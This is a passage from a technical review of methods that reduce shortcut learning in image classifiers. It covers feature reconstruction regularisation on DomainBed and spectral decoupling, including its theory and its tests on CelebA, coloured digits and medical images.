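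These are good controls, and the standard deviations over five runs were mostly below one point, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. But the paper does not compare FRR with another strong penalty on the head. Qiu and colleagues found that retraining the last layer on the original training data with a heavy L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, considerably improved robustness. In the copied-feature example, an L1 penalty removes the advantage of having copies. The penalty on an effective weight of 1 is the same whether one unit carries it or five units share it, so every split between the two features that meets the margin has the same penalty. L1 might still have failed on the joined images, where the digits are also the easier half to classify. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of FRR-L's gain requires a decoder.

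The ERM baseline might also have been stronger if training had stopped earlier. The ERM networks trained for 500 epochs, and Tsoy and Konstantinov's image experiments support the idea that features from the middle of training can be more useful out of distribution than those from the end.

### Results on DomainBed

DomainBed is closer to ordinary practice, since one backbone processes the whole image and nobody deliberately adds a shortcut to the data. Addepalli and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and used each domain of a dataset in turn as the test domain. They chose FRR's settings by accuracy on held-out images from the training domains. FRR did not need domain labels.

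They also combined FRR with a method that averages a network's weights. In *SWAD*, Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021) took this average over every training step from when the validation loss stops improving until it starts to rise. They argued that the averaged network generalises better because it lies in a flat region, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

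| Dataset | Domains | ERM | FRR-L | Full FRR | SWAD | SWAD + FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches | 85.5 | 85.7 | 87.5 | 88.1 | 89.2 |
| VLCS | Four collections of photographs | 77.5 | 76.6 | 77.6 | 79.1 | 80.0 |
| OfficeHome | Art, clip art, product pictures, photographs | 66.5 | 68.4 | 69.4 | 70.6 | 70.3 |
| TerraIncognita | Animals photographed at four locations | 46.1 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 50.0 | 53.2 |
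| DomainNet | Six styles, from photographs to quick drawings | 40.9 | 44.2 | 45.1 | 46.5 | 46.2 |
| Average | | 63.3 | 65.7 | 66.8 | 66.9 | 67.9 |

The averages are the ones Addepalli and colleagues published. Averaging the individual scores instead gives 66.7 for full FRR and 67.8 for SWAD with FRR. These differences from the published averages matter only when methods are within a few tenths of a point of each other.

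Nearly half of the total gain over ERM came from TerraIncognita, where accuracy rose by 8.0 points. It rose by 4.2 points on DomainNet, 2.9 on OfficeHome, 2.0 on PACS and only 0.1 on VLCS. (The paper's text gives the 8-point gain for DomainNet, but its table clearly shows it for TerraIncognita.) When feature reconstruction was added to SWAD, TerraIncognita accounted for an even larger share of the gain. Accuracy rose by 3.2 points there and by about 1 point each on PACS and VLCS, but fell by 0.3 points each on OfficeHome and DomainNet. Without TerraIncognita, the average gain over SWAD would have been 0.35 points.

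On TerraIncognita, SWAD with FRR outperformed SWAD alone at all four locations, by 1.1 to 4.7 points. On VLCS, most of the gain came from LabelMe, one of the four collections.

FRR helped most with animals, possibly because the ERM network relied on the scenery around each camera. Addepalli and colleagues did not count feature copies or test reliance on backgrounds in the DomainBed networks, so the accuracies can't confirm that FRR worked there by making the networks use neglected features.

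The stages also contributed differently than on the joined images. On TerraIncognita, retraining the head alone brought 7.6 of the 8.0 points. Averaged over all five datasets, fine-tuning the backbone added about 1 point to FRR-L, compared with 9 on the joined images. These networks differ from those used on the joined images in many ways, including their pretraining, but the smaller gain would be expected if the last stage works best when the harder feature has its own backbone.

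### How firm the baselines are

FRR's average gain over ERM is 3.4 points in the FRR paper's main comparison, but 2.6 points against a second set of ERM results in the appendix. The second set, which has one result for each dataset, averages 64.2%, compared with 63.3% for the ERM results in the main comparison. The gain shrinks most on DomainNet, from 4.2 points to 1.1, where the second ERM result is 44.0%. On TerraIncognita, the gain is still 6.3 points.

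Independent runs of the older methods vary by similar amounts. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran ERM with a ResNet-50 and got 49.0% on TerraIncognita, which would leave FRR 5.1 points ahead. In the same experiments, CORAL, which aligns the statistics of hidden features across domains, reached only 41.6%, six points below its usual published score. *Preserving Silent Features for Domain Generalization* (2024) reran SWAD on VLCS and got 78.1%, a point below the original result, even though it used the test domain to select models. That one-point gap is as large as FRR's average gain over SWAD.

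The paper's claim to a new state of the art is therefore weaker than its claim to beat ERM. Among methods without weight averaging, FRR's closest competitor was MIRO, which keeps a network's features informative about those of the pretrained model. MIRO averaged 65.9%, about a point below FRR, but was ahead on VLCS and OfficeHome. Addepalli and colleagues did not include MIRO in their comparison of weight-averaging methods. The best earlier combination in that comparison was SWAD with CORAL, for which Cha and colleagues had reported 67.3% in 2021, and SWAD with FRR beat it by about half a point. *Domain Generalization via Nuclear Norm Regularization* (2023) lists SWAD with MIRO at 68.1%, slightly above SWAD with FRR.

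The nuclear norm method scored 67.8% with SWAD, the same as FRR. Its penalty is the sum of the singular values of the feature matrix, which favours hidden features that vary along fewer directions. This seems opposed to using all predictive features, although FRR's last stage also narrows the hidden layer towards what the head uses. The equal scores of two penalties with such different motivations are a reason not to treat a gain on DomainBed as evidence for the feature replication hypothesis.

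Addepalli and colleagues reported gains over the best existing methods on DomainBed of up to 5% in an earlier abstract and up to 3% in the paper itself. The average lead over the strongest competitor in either half of their comparison was about 1 point.

### The decoder and the extra training

Addepalli and colleagues also tested other decoders on three of the datasets, retraining only the head.

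| Method | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 66.0 |
| FRR-L with the head's own weights as decoder | 85.2 | 68.2 | 49.4 | 67.6 |
| FRR-L with a two-layer decoder | 84.6 | 65.6 | 52.5 | 67.6 |
| FRR-L with a separate linear decoder | 85.7 | 68.4 | 53.7 | 69.3 |

(The paper gives the ERM average as 65.3, but ERM's three scores average 66.0.) The separate linear decoder did best on every dataset. The two-layer decoder was worse than ERM on PACS and OfficeHome but gained 6.4 points on TerraIncognita. Either the gain on TerraIncognita needs only a crude version of the penalty, or part of it comes from something else that all these versions share.

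Additional training is one possible explanation for FRR's gains on DomainBed. After the ERM stage, FRR trained the head for 3,000 steps and the backbone for another 5,000, or 5,000 and 10,000 on DomainNet. Addepalli and colleagues tuned FRR's settings but used suggested settings for the baselines. They did not report a DomainBed control with the same stages and the penalty set to zero. On the joined images, that control gained less than 2 points, but those networks had trained for hundreds of epochs and already classified nearly every image correctly. Fine-tuning a pretrained network on an unfamiliar kind of photograph may leave more room for improvement.

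Later work strengthens this concern. Teterwak and colleagues built a stronger baseline, ERM++, that still minimises the ordinary training loss. According to *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026), its improvements come from warming up the classifier, controlling how the backbone is fine-tuned, and averaging parameters. FRR retrains the head before adjusting the backbone, which resembles the first two, and SWAD supplies the third. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) quotes Teterwak and colleagues' conclusion that ERM++ outperforms all recent state-of-the-art methods on DomainBed. An improved training procedure can evidently produce gains as large as FRR's, though FRR's penalty may still have contributed to its results.

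A convincing test would take an ERM network through all of FRR's stages, search over learning rates just as widely, and compare a penalty strength of zero with the strength chosen by validation. TerraIncognita would be the most informative dataset, because the gain there is too large for the choice of baseline alone to explain.

### Replications and later use

As of December 2026, no independent replication of FRR appears to have been published, either on DomainBed or on either digit dataset. The follow-up results come from its inventors. Netrapalli's talk slides, *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, give a DomainBed result of 68.4% for FRR combined with a second method, DAFT, compared with 67.9% for FRR alone and 66.9% for DAFT alone. The slides do not break the result down by dataset.

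DAFT starts from the observation that small image changes designed to cause errors easily disrupt networks that rely on these same simple features. Netrapalli reports that such changes reduced the accuracy of a network relying on colour from 99% to 53%, while a network relying on shape fell only to 85%. DAFT therefore freezes an ERM backbone, trains the head on images altered in this way, and uses the result to teach a smaller network. If DAFT's half-point gain over FRR is real, correcting for the number of copies leaves some of the problem unsolved.

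*Efficient and Effective Algorithms for Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, the thesis of FRR's first author, Addepalli, presents FRR and two later methods that do not depend on reconstruction. The first trains several networks with different image alterations or domains and repeatedly averages their weights. The second transfers the generalisation of large vision-language models to ordinary image classifiers.

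Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) cite FRR in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* but, instead of adopting it, change the network's activation functions, the simple nonlinear functions applied within each layer. They found that different learned activation functions could steer a network towards different features of an image. Unlike FRR-L, their method changes which features the network learns.

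### DomainBed since 2022

DomainBed was built to make comparisons of this kind fairer. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits it with showing that many earlier gains came more from inconsistent evaluation than from better algorithms. In the original tests, no method beat ERM by more than 1 point. FRR's published advantage of 3.4 points looks large by comparison, but ERM baselines have become stronger since then.

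*Exploring Dualistic Meta-Learning to Enhance Domain Generalization in Open Set Scenarios* (2026) still compares methods with the old ERM scores of 46.1% on TerraIncognita and 40.9% on DomainNet, although other runs of ERM have reached 49.0% and 44.0%. FRR's gain was largest on these two datasets. On PACS, by contrast, some reported ERM scores have fallen. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) puts ERM at 83.8% and GMoE, which divides the work among specialised subnetworks, at 87.3%. FRR's 87.5% from 2022 would still be competitive in that table, though differences in setup rule out a close comparison.

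Pretraining now affects DomainBed scores more than the choice of regulariser does. MIRO with SWAD averages 72.4% on OfficeHome when it starts from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. With large-scale pretraining, it reaches 87.6% in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024). That difference is about five times FRR's gain over ERM on the same dataset. The same paper divides the test images by how well the pretrained model already matches them to their labels. On OfficeHome, MIRO with SWAD scored 90.5% on the well-matched images and 59.0% on the others. On TerraIncognita, it scored 62.1% on the well-matched images, 21.1% on the others and 57.4% overall.

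When pretraining covers the test domain well, the training objective may hardly matter. The method in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) beat recent baselines by 2 to 4 points on average on three DomainBed datasets. But with a fully fine-tuned ResNet-18 tested on PACS photographs, it scored 95.0% and ERM scored 95.1%. Those photographs resemble the ImageNet images used in pretraining, so there was little left to gain.

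*Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (2025) argues that existing benchmarks have too few classes and images to evaluate models such as CLIP well, and adds a larger one based on ImageNet. The poorly matched images in TerraIncognita are harder for current models and would be a better place to look for a benefit from FRR, because a score of 21.1% leaves much room for improvement. They would also test whether the pretrained backbone represents the animals at all, as FRR assumes.

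## Penalising large outputs: spectral decoupling

Unlike FRR, which starts from a network already trained with ERM, spectral decoupling (SD) applies during backbone training and needs no decoder. It replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared logits. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Gradient Starvation* as a remedy for the problem of that name.

### How a strong feature starves a weak one

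Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units on points in the plane that formed two interleaved crescents, one for each class. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes, with a gap of only 0.1. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the data. Longer training, weight decay, a different optimiser and a different architecture all failed to restore the curved boundary.

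They argue that an example with a large logit in the right direction adds almost no gradient. Once the horizontal coordinate has given every example such a logit, little gradient remains for learning the vertical one. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) uses the same argument to explain why ordinary classifiers fit the majority of examples with a spurious feature and then overfit the exceptions.

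To make this precise, Pezeshki and colleagues study a very wide network with two classes. The weights of such a network change so little during training that the logits are almost linear in them:

$$\hat y = \Phi\,\theta.$$

Here $\hat y$ is the vector of logits for the $n$ training examples, $\theta$ is the vector of changes in the weights since the start of training, and $\Phi$ is the matrix of derivatives of each logit with respect to each weight. In this section, the margin of example $i$ is its logit multiplied by its label, $m_i = y_i \hat y_i$, which is positive when the network classifies the example correctly. This margin measures the size of the output, not the distance from the boundary that defines the maximum-margin classifier.

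A singular value decomposition then splits the matrix of label-adjusted derivatives into separate directions:

$$Y\Phi = U S V^\top,$$

where $Y$ is the diagonal matrix of labels. Each row of $V^\top$ is a feature, in the sense of a direction in the space of weights. It need not match a recognisable property such as colour. The diagonal entry $s_j$ of $S$ is the strength of feature $j$, and column $j$ of $U$ shows how much of it each example contains. If all the entries in that column are positive, the feature points to the right label in every example. The network's response to the features is $z = U^\top m$, which adds up the margins with these entries as weights.

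Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d (s_i^2)} < 0,$$

where $z_j^*$ is the response to feature $j$ at the end of training. In words, making one feature stronger lowers the network's final response to the other. The definition concerns only the end state. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that Pezeshki and colleagues do not explicitly show gradients shrinking over the course of training.

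### From weight decay to a penalty on the logits

With weight decay, the loss is

$$\sum_i \ln(1+e^{-m_i}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

Pezeshki and colleagues rewrite its minimisation as a maximisation over new variables $\alpha_i$, one for each example. These are called dual variables. At the solution,

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{m_i}},$$

which is also the size of the cross-entropy gradient on example $i$. It equals 1/2 at the start of training and approaches zero as the margin grows, so it measures how much signal the example still supplies.

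Setting the derivative with respect to the weights to zero gives $\theta = \frac{1}{\lambda}(Y\Phi)^\top\alpha$, and multiplying by $Y\Phi$ gives the margins:

$$m = \frac{1}{\lambda}\, U S^2 U^\top \alpha .$$

The off-diagonal entries of the coupling matrix $US^2U^\top$ link the examples, so the margin of one depends on the signal from the others. If many examples share a strong feature, each of them raises the margins of the rest. The $\alpha_i$ of these examples then shrink, which reduces the signal from which the network could have learned a weaker feature.

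The coupling disappears if all features have the same strength, or if each feature occurs in only one example. Pezeshki and colleagues therefore analysed a small departure from the case of one feature per example, in which two features of unequal strength overlap slightly. They proved that the stronger feature starves the weaker one, using approximations that hold for weak coupling and weak weight decay.

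SD replaces $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ with $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\hat y\rVert^2$. In terms of the features, the new penalty is $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert SV^\top\theta\rVert^2$, so it presses hardest on the strongest directions. Solving for the weights again brings in a factor $S^{-2}$, which cancels the strengths:

$$m = \frac{1}{\lambda}\, U S^2 S^{-2} U^\top \alpha = \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}.$$

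Each example's margin now depends only on its own $\alpha_i$. This step does not assume weak coupling or only two features, but it does require a network that can set each training example's logit independently. Otherwise, $UU^\top$ is not the identity matrix and some coupling remains.

Pezeshki and colleagues illustrated the result with two examples. The first feature helps to classify both, with entries 0.8 and 0.6. The second has entries −0.6 and 0.8, so it misleads on one example and helps on the other. They kept the second feature's strength at 2 and raised the first's from 2 to 6. Solving the equations above with $\lambda = 0.1$ for both penalties gives these final responses:

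| Strength of feature 1 | Weight decay: feature 1 | Weight decay: feature 2 | SD: feature 1 | SD: feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.71 | 0.53 | 2.29 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 5.25 | 0.46 | 2.29 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 6.23 | 0.36 | 2.29 | 0.33 |

With weight decay, the response to the second feature falls by a third, while neither response changes with SD. In absolute terms, the network responds less to the weak feature with SD, since 0.33 is below every value in the weight-decay column. The benefit of SD is in the relative size of the two responses. When the first feature has strength 6, the network responds to it 17 times as strongly as to the second with weight decay, and 7 times as strongly with SD.

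### Where the margins settle

For a single example, SD minimises $\ln(1+e^{-m}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}m^2$. The cross-entropy pushes the margin up with force $\text{sigmoid}(-m) = 1/(1+e^{m})$, and the penalty pulls it back with force $\lambda m$. The margin settles where the two are equal:

$$\text{sigmoid}(-m) = \lambda m .$$

For $\lambda = 0.1$ the solution is $m \approx 1.63$, which gives the right label a probability of 84%. Weakening the penalty to $\lambda = 0.01$ raises the solution to $m \approx 3.36$ and the probability to 97%. Without the penalty there is no solution, because a larger margin always lowers the loss.

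Suppose colour predicts the correct label for nine of ten training examples and shape does so for all ten, and the network, using colour alone, has reached a margin of 1.63 on those nine. The tenth example, say a black swan, then has a margin of −1.63. Under ordinary training, each of the nine still pushes the weight on colour up with a force of 0.163, for a total of 1.47. The black swan pushes it down with a force of only 0.84, so the weight keeps growing.

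With SD, the gradients from the loss and the penalty cancel on each of the nine. On the black swan they point the same way, because the penalty also pulls a wrong logit towards zero, so the loss gradient of 0.837 and the penalty gradient of 0.163 add up to 1. All the remaining gradient therefore comes from the example that colour gets wrong, and it lowers the weight on colour and raises the weight on shape. As the weight on shape grows, the logits of the nine would rise above 1.63, so the penalty lowers the weight on colour further.

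A network with many weights can also learn to classify the black swan correctly by memorising it. The penalty does not prevent this, since a memorised example can have a margin of 1.63 like any other. And if colour predicts the label in every example, no example is left to supply any gradient.

### Coloured digits

Pezeshki and colleagues used an earlier and harder version of Coloured MNIST than the one in the FRR experiments. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a classifier that uses only shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. Colour matches the label for 90% of the images in one half of the training data, 80% in the other half, and only 10% in the test data. The figures are percentage accuracies averaged over ten runs.

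| Method | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 91.1 | 23.7 |
| SD | 70.0 | 68.4 |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | 70.5 | 67.1 |
| Risk extrapolation (REx) | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| ERM on grey digits | 73.5 | 73.0 |

IRM and REx train predictors to work equally well in several training environments, so they require labels showing which half of the data each image came from. SD reached about the same accuracy when trained on the pooled data without those labels. However, its settings, like those of the other methods, were chosen using the test environment.

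To find out what the SD network had learned, Pezeshki and colleagues tested the trained networks on four kinds of image: grey digits, coloured digits, blank grey images and blank coloured images. On blank images with the reversed colours, ERM and SD both scored 9.4%, so both had learned to predict from colour. IRM scored 49.6%, as a network that ignores colour should. The ERM network was completely certain of its answers, with an entropy of 0.00, whereas the SD network's entropy was 0.41. On coloured digits, where shape could contradict colour, ERM scored 23.9% and SD 67.2%. The SD network still used colour, but with less confidence, so shape could override it.

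To reach 68.4%, the SD network must have followed shape in roughly nine out of ten test images where colour and shape conflict. These conflicts occur in 70% of the test images. A network that always followed colour in these cases would score 10%, one that followed each feature half the time would score 42.5%, and one that always followed shape would score 75%.

Yet colour was the better predictor in training, at about 85% against 75%. The most accurate network for the training distribution would follow colour whenever the two features disagreed, and an ordinary least-squares fit to them would give colour twice the weight of shape. The theory of decoupling does not explain why SD should favour shape so clearly. Choosing the settings by test accuracy probably helped, since it favoured settings that made the network rely on shape. Pezeshki and colleagues present the result only as a sign that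 SD offers some control over what a network learns.

### Hair colour and small perturbations

The largest gain on photographs came on CelebA, where Pezeshki and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and again averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.6 | 40.4 |
| SD with class-specific targets | 91.6 | 83.2 |
| Learning from Failure | not reported | 81.2 |
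| Group DRO | 91.8 | 87.8 |

Learning from Failure trains two networks at once. Group DRO directly minimises the loss of the worst group and needs the gender of every person in the training data. SD came within five points of Group DRO without using gender in its loss.

This was not the plain penalty, however. For CelebA, Pezeshki and colleagues used

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}(\hat y - \gamma)^2,$$

with separate values of $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ for blond and dark hair, because the variant worked better than the original. In a medical-imaging test with one dominant feature, *Spectral decoupling allows training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (2021) likewise found a gain only with the variant.

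Besides limiting the logits, the targets favour the blond class. With the published settings, $\lambda = 0.012$ and $\gamma = 2.5$ for blond hair, a blond example settles at a logit of about +4.0. For dark hair, with $\lambda = 0.088$ and $\gamma = 0.44$, the logit settles between −1.5 and −1.9, depending on whether the target applies to the logit or to the margin. Training therefore pushes blond examples much further from the boundary than dark ones, which makes the network more likely to predict "blond" for anyone. The worst group is blond men, so part of its improvement may come from correcting for the shortage of blond examples and not from relying less on gender. Ordinary training with extra weight on the blond class would have separated the two effects, but the comparison does not include it.

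The ERM baseline was also low. When Puli and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for worst-group accuracy, ERM reached 72.8% on CelebA and SD reached 81.4%, so SD's gain shrank from 43 points to about 9.

In their remaining experiment, Pezeshki and colleagues measured resistance to small changes in the image. They trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR photographs and searched for perturbations of size at most 0.05 that would make it fail. With ten classes, the penalty raised accuracy on the perturbed images from 30.1% to 67.7%, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 93%. With a hundred classes, it raised accuracy on perturbed images from 14.3% to 24.9% and on ordinary images from 69.2% to 70.5%. Stronger penalties lowered ordinary accuracy. The gains on perturbed images are large, but they are indirect evidence about features, because a network with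 a wider gap between its boundary and the data may have learned more features or may use the same ones more smoothly.

### Decoupled features or even margins

Puli and colleagues accept that SD works but dispute the reason. On their linear task, where ERM had relied on a large-scale shortcut and memorised its exceptions, a model trained with SD reached 100% accuracy after the shortcut reversed. The starvation theorem does not cover this task, because it assumes that the inner products between different training examples are close to zero, and here many exceed 100. Exact decoupling is also impossible, because a model with 300 weights cannot set 1,000 logits independently.

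Their own explanation is that SD favours equal margins. A network that relies on a shortcut gives large margins to the examples where the shortcut is right and small ones to the exceptions. Ordinary training allows this, since the maximum-margin classifier only needs every margin to reach a minimum. A penalty on large logits discourages it because the best margin is the same for every example. Puli and colleagues proved that, in the linear task with more examples than inputs, the only classifier with equal margins on all examples uses the perfect feature alone.

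They also built three other losses designed only to stop margins from growing past a threshold. On CelebA, these scored between 79.4% and 82.8% on the worst group, compared with 81.4% for SD. The margin account predicts this similarity, while the original theory gives no reason to expect it. The two accounts agree when the network can fit every logit freely, because the decoupled equation gives all examples the same margin. The margin account is more useful because it also covers networks that cannot fit every logit freely.

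However, a network with more weights than examples can reach equal margins in many ways, including memorisation, and the theorem does not establish which of them training will find. Puli and colleagues rely on experiments for that case, where they combined the new losses with weight decay.

### When one feature is perfect

If SD rewards equal margins, a spurious feature that always predicts the label can supply them. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, makes this objection in one sentence, saying that SD needs a dataset in which no single simple feature is perfectly predictive. Yunis then uses a different method on the joined digits and photographs.

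In the example of white swans and black bears, colour is ±3 and shape is ±1. Any head whose weights satisfy $3a + b = 1.63$ gives both animals a margin of 1.63, so the penalty is the same for all such heads. Gradient descent from zero reaches weights of 0.49 on colour and 0.16 on shape. The maximum-margin weights have the same 3:1 ratio, so SD has changed only their size. A black swan gets a logit of −1.3, and the network still labels it a bear.

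Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate their aim with a case of this kind. A network is trained on a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. It can learn chess or learn to follow the arrows, and they argue that learning to follow the arrows is harmless as long as the network also learns chess. But the arrows are always right, so once the network has reached the settled margin on every position by following them, SD supplies no gradient for learning chess.

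Coloured MNIST meets Yunis's condition. Colour predicts the wrong label for about 15% of the training images, and shape does so for 25%, so neither feature can give every example the same margin. CelebA also meets the condition, because gender is a poor predictor of hair colour for the many women with dark hair. The main evidence that SD reduces reliance on a known spurious feature therefore comes from datasets with many exceptions to that feature. It does not show that SD would help on Shah and colleagues' joined images, where the digit always predicts the correct label.

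The crescents are a partial counterexample. After the shift, a straight line classified every point correctly, but SD still produced a curved boundary with a wide gap. This is because a straight boundary gives small logits to points near it and large logits to distant ones. The feature that separated the classes could not equalise the margins, so the vertical coordinate was still useful.

The same is true of the copied-feature example. Either feature classifies everything correctly, but a linear head that uses only one has uneven margins because of that feature's noise. SD's loss depends only on the effective weights $a$ and $b$, so the five copies make no difference. The loss is also convex and symmetric in $a$ and $b$, so its minimum is at $a = b$ for any penalty strength. SD thus reaches the same equal weights as FRR and keeps 100% accuracy when the copied feature turns into noise.

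SD also corrects for scale, which FRR does not. If we add equal relative noise to colour and shape in the swan example, SD makes both contribute equally to the logit, even though colour is three times as large. The black swan's logit is then about zero.

SD also differs from FRR when one feature is noisier than the other. FRR keeps the weights equal, whereas SD, with normally distributed noise, gives the inverse-variance weights of the most accurate linear classifier. Under SD, the weight on shape therefore approaches zero as the noise in colour does. SD loses less accuracy in-distribution than FRR, but it offers less protection if the cleaner feature later fails.

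The objection therefore needs a small correction. It matters whether the network can turn a feature into equal margins, not only whether the feature always predicts the label. These conditions differ for a linear head, but a deep network can often produce equal margins from a feature that always predicts the label, because it can map every shade of white to one value and every shade of black to another. Colour then gives every example the same margin, as in the noiseless case. The crescent network did not do this with the horizontal coordinate, but it would have had to exploit a very narrow gap. The difference between black and white would be far easier to exploit.

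### What newer theory adds

*The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) gives evidence that margins also settle under a wider family of penalties. In a linear classifier trained on normally distributed data, penalising the logits made them cluster around a finite target instead of growing without limit. The paper describes this outcome as a geometric compromise, in which training moves toward the weights that cluster all the logits as tightly as possible around the target.

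SD therefore resembles training with squared error, which also pulls every example towards a fixed output. Pezeshki and colleagues had considered squared error as an alternative and saw the choice of target as its main difficulty, because examples of a class, such as cats, differ in how strongly they resemble it. But plain SD also sets a common target, through $\lambda$. If their linearised network can fit every training logit, gradient descent with SD ends at the squared-error solution multiplied by the margin at which SD settles. The two networks then classify every new example identically, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

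Lim and colleagues proved a related result for linear networks that cannot fit every example exactly. As the SD penalty grows, the ratios between the feature weights approach those of squared-error training. A strong penalty keeps the logits small (at $\lambda = 1$ the margin already settles at 0.40), and the cross-entropy is nearly linear for small logits. Adding the squared penalty therefore gives approximately a squared error around a small target.

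Squared error does not remove shortcuts, however. Lim and colleagues derived their uneven cluster weights for squared-error training, and a very strong SD penalty gives these weights the same ratio. The imbalance comes from noise within the clusters and their unequal sizes, so it remains even when no example has a large margin. They saw the same convergence in a two-layer network with four clusters of points, where the SD boundary matched the squared-error boundary at a penalty strength of 1. Adding SD to squared-error training did not move the boundary.

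This failure can happen even when the shortcut is imperfect. Exceptions to the shortcut give SD a usable gradient, but if they are rare and the data are noisy, the best compromise between the margins still favours the shortcut.

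## Independent tests of spectral decoupling on hospital images and multi-bias data

Pezeshki and colleagues tested SD on data with one dominant spurious feature at a time. Medical images can vary in many ways at once, because hospitals differ in scanners, chemicals and patients, and nobody can list all the differences in advance. Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues tested SD on two diagnostic tasks in *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (2022; first released in 2021 as *Spectral decoupling allows training transferable neural networks in medical imaging*). Replacing weight decay with SD raised accuracy by 9.5 points on prostate slides from an outside hospital, and they recommended SD for all neural networks intended for clinical use.

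### Prostate slides from two hospitals

The training slides came from Helsinki University Hospital and showed tissue from patients who had their prostates removed in 2014 or 2015. The laboratory stained each slice with haematoxylin, which colours cell nuclei, and eosin, which colours most of the rest. Pohjonen and colleagues cut the scanned slides into millions of square tiles and trained networks to label each tile cancerous or benign. They used nine of the 30 patients for validation and testing, so the training tiles came from at most 21 people. All the training slides were scanned on the same scanner.

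They trained five networks with weight decay and five with the plain SD penalty. Both groups also used augmentation, which randomly alters the training images to add variety. The four test sets were held-out patients on the same scanner, slides from a second Helsinki scanner, 60 later Helsinki patients, and a public collection from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands. SD did better on all four, and its gains grew with distance from the training data, from 0.35 points to 1.0, 3.6 and, at Radboud, 9.5.

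Five runs per method show how much the result depends on chance in training, but not how much the gain would vary between hospitals, because Radboud is the only outside hospital in this experiment.

Most of the SD networks' gain on the Radboud slides seems to come from being less sensitive to stain strength. When Pohjonen and colleagues adjusted the Radboud colours to match Helsinki's, the weight-decay networks gained 7.5 points, which put them about 2 points below what the SD networks scored on the unadjusted slides. The SD networks also improved with the adjustment. Lower sensitivity to stain is useful, but it is weak evidence that the SD networks had learned additional signs of cancer.

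A simulation with altered Helsinki slides gave similar results. Under the most severe changes, the weight-decay networks trained without augmentation fell to about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. Augmentation, which included random sharpening, recovered almost 40 percentage points on sharpened images, and SD added another 4.6. SD also added 12.4 points on heavily blurred images and up to 8.5 on slides with less eosin, although the augmentation covered neither change. With less haematoxylin, all the networks got worse to a similar degree. Every SD network in these tests was also trained with augmentation, so the results show only what SD adds to augmentation.

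### A planted shortcut and a real one

Pohjonen and colleagues also added a shortcut by cutting 16 small squares per tile from 25% of the benign training tiles and 2.5% of the cancerous ones. In the test, every cancerous tile had squares cut out and no benign tile did.

| Training | Accuracy (standard deviation) | Cancerous tiles detected (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 75.2% (1.9) | 52.3% (3.9) |
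| SD with class-specific targets | 83.7% (2.0) | 71.5% (4.6) |
| Weight decay, squares missing from every training tile | 87.5% (0.9) | 83.2% (3.6) |

With five runs per method, the 95% confidence interval for the 8.5-point gain is about 6 to 11 points. However, the plain penalty did not help, and Pohjonen and colleagues chose SD's settings on the test set. Small changes to those settings lowered accuracy significantly.

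The gain may also have little to do with the squared terms. As on CelebA, the class-specific settings favour one class. If the network has one logit per tile, the logits settle at about +6 for cancerous tiles and between −1 and −2.6 for benign ones. The figures in the table imply that accuracy on benign tiles fell from about 98% to 96% as the networks detected more cancer. A network that had only become more likely to answer "cancerous" would show the same pattern. Pohjonen and colleagues also compared class activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the answer, and found no significant difference between SD and weight decay.

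Pohjonen and colleagues studied the real shortcut in chest X-rays. They trained networks to detect COVID-19 on a collection in which positive and negative patients came from the same hospitals. They then added 114,227 X-rays of negative patients from a single centre in Valencia, so that a network could classify most negative images correctly by recognising where they came from. The test images came from other collections, with patients from at least 51 countries.

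The measure was AUROC, the probability that a network ranks a random positive image above a random negative one. The paper reports scores of 0.812 for weight decay and 0.778 for SD with the first training set, and 0.747 and 0.711 after the addition. But it repeatedly states elsewhere that SD did significantly better, so the scores are probably swapped. If so, SD gained about 0.035 in both cases. The 95% intervals extend about 0.01 on either side of each score, but they reflect the sampling of test images and not the variation between training runs. A general tendency to answer "positive" does not change AUROC, so it can't explain this gain.

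Yet SD did not stop the networks from using the shortcut. Adding the Valencia images lowered both methods' scores by almost the same amount (0.065 and 0.067), although it increased the training data more than tenfold. Pohjonen and colleagues concluded that SD's advantage probably came from robustness to differences between images rather than from avoiding the shortcut.

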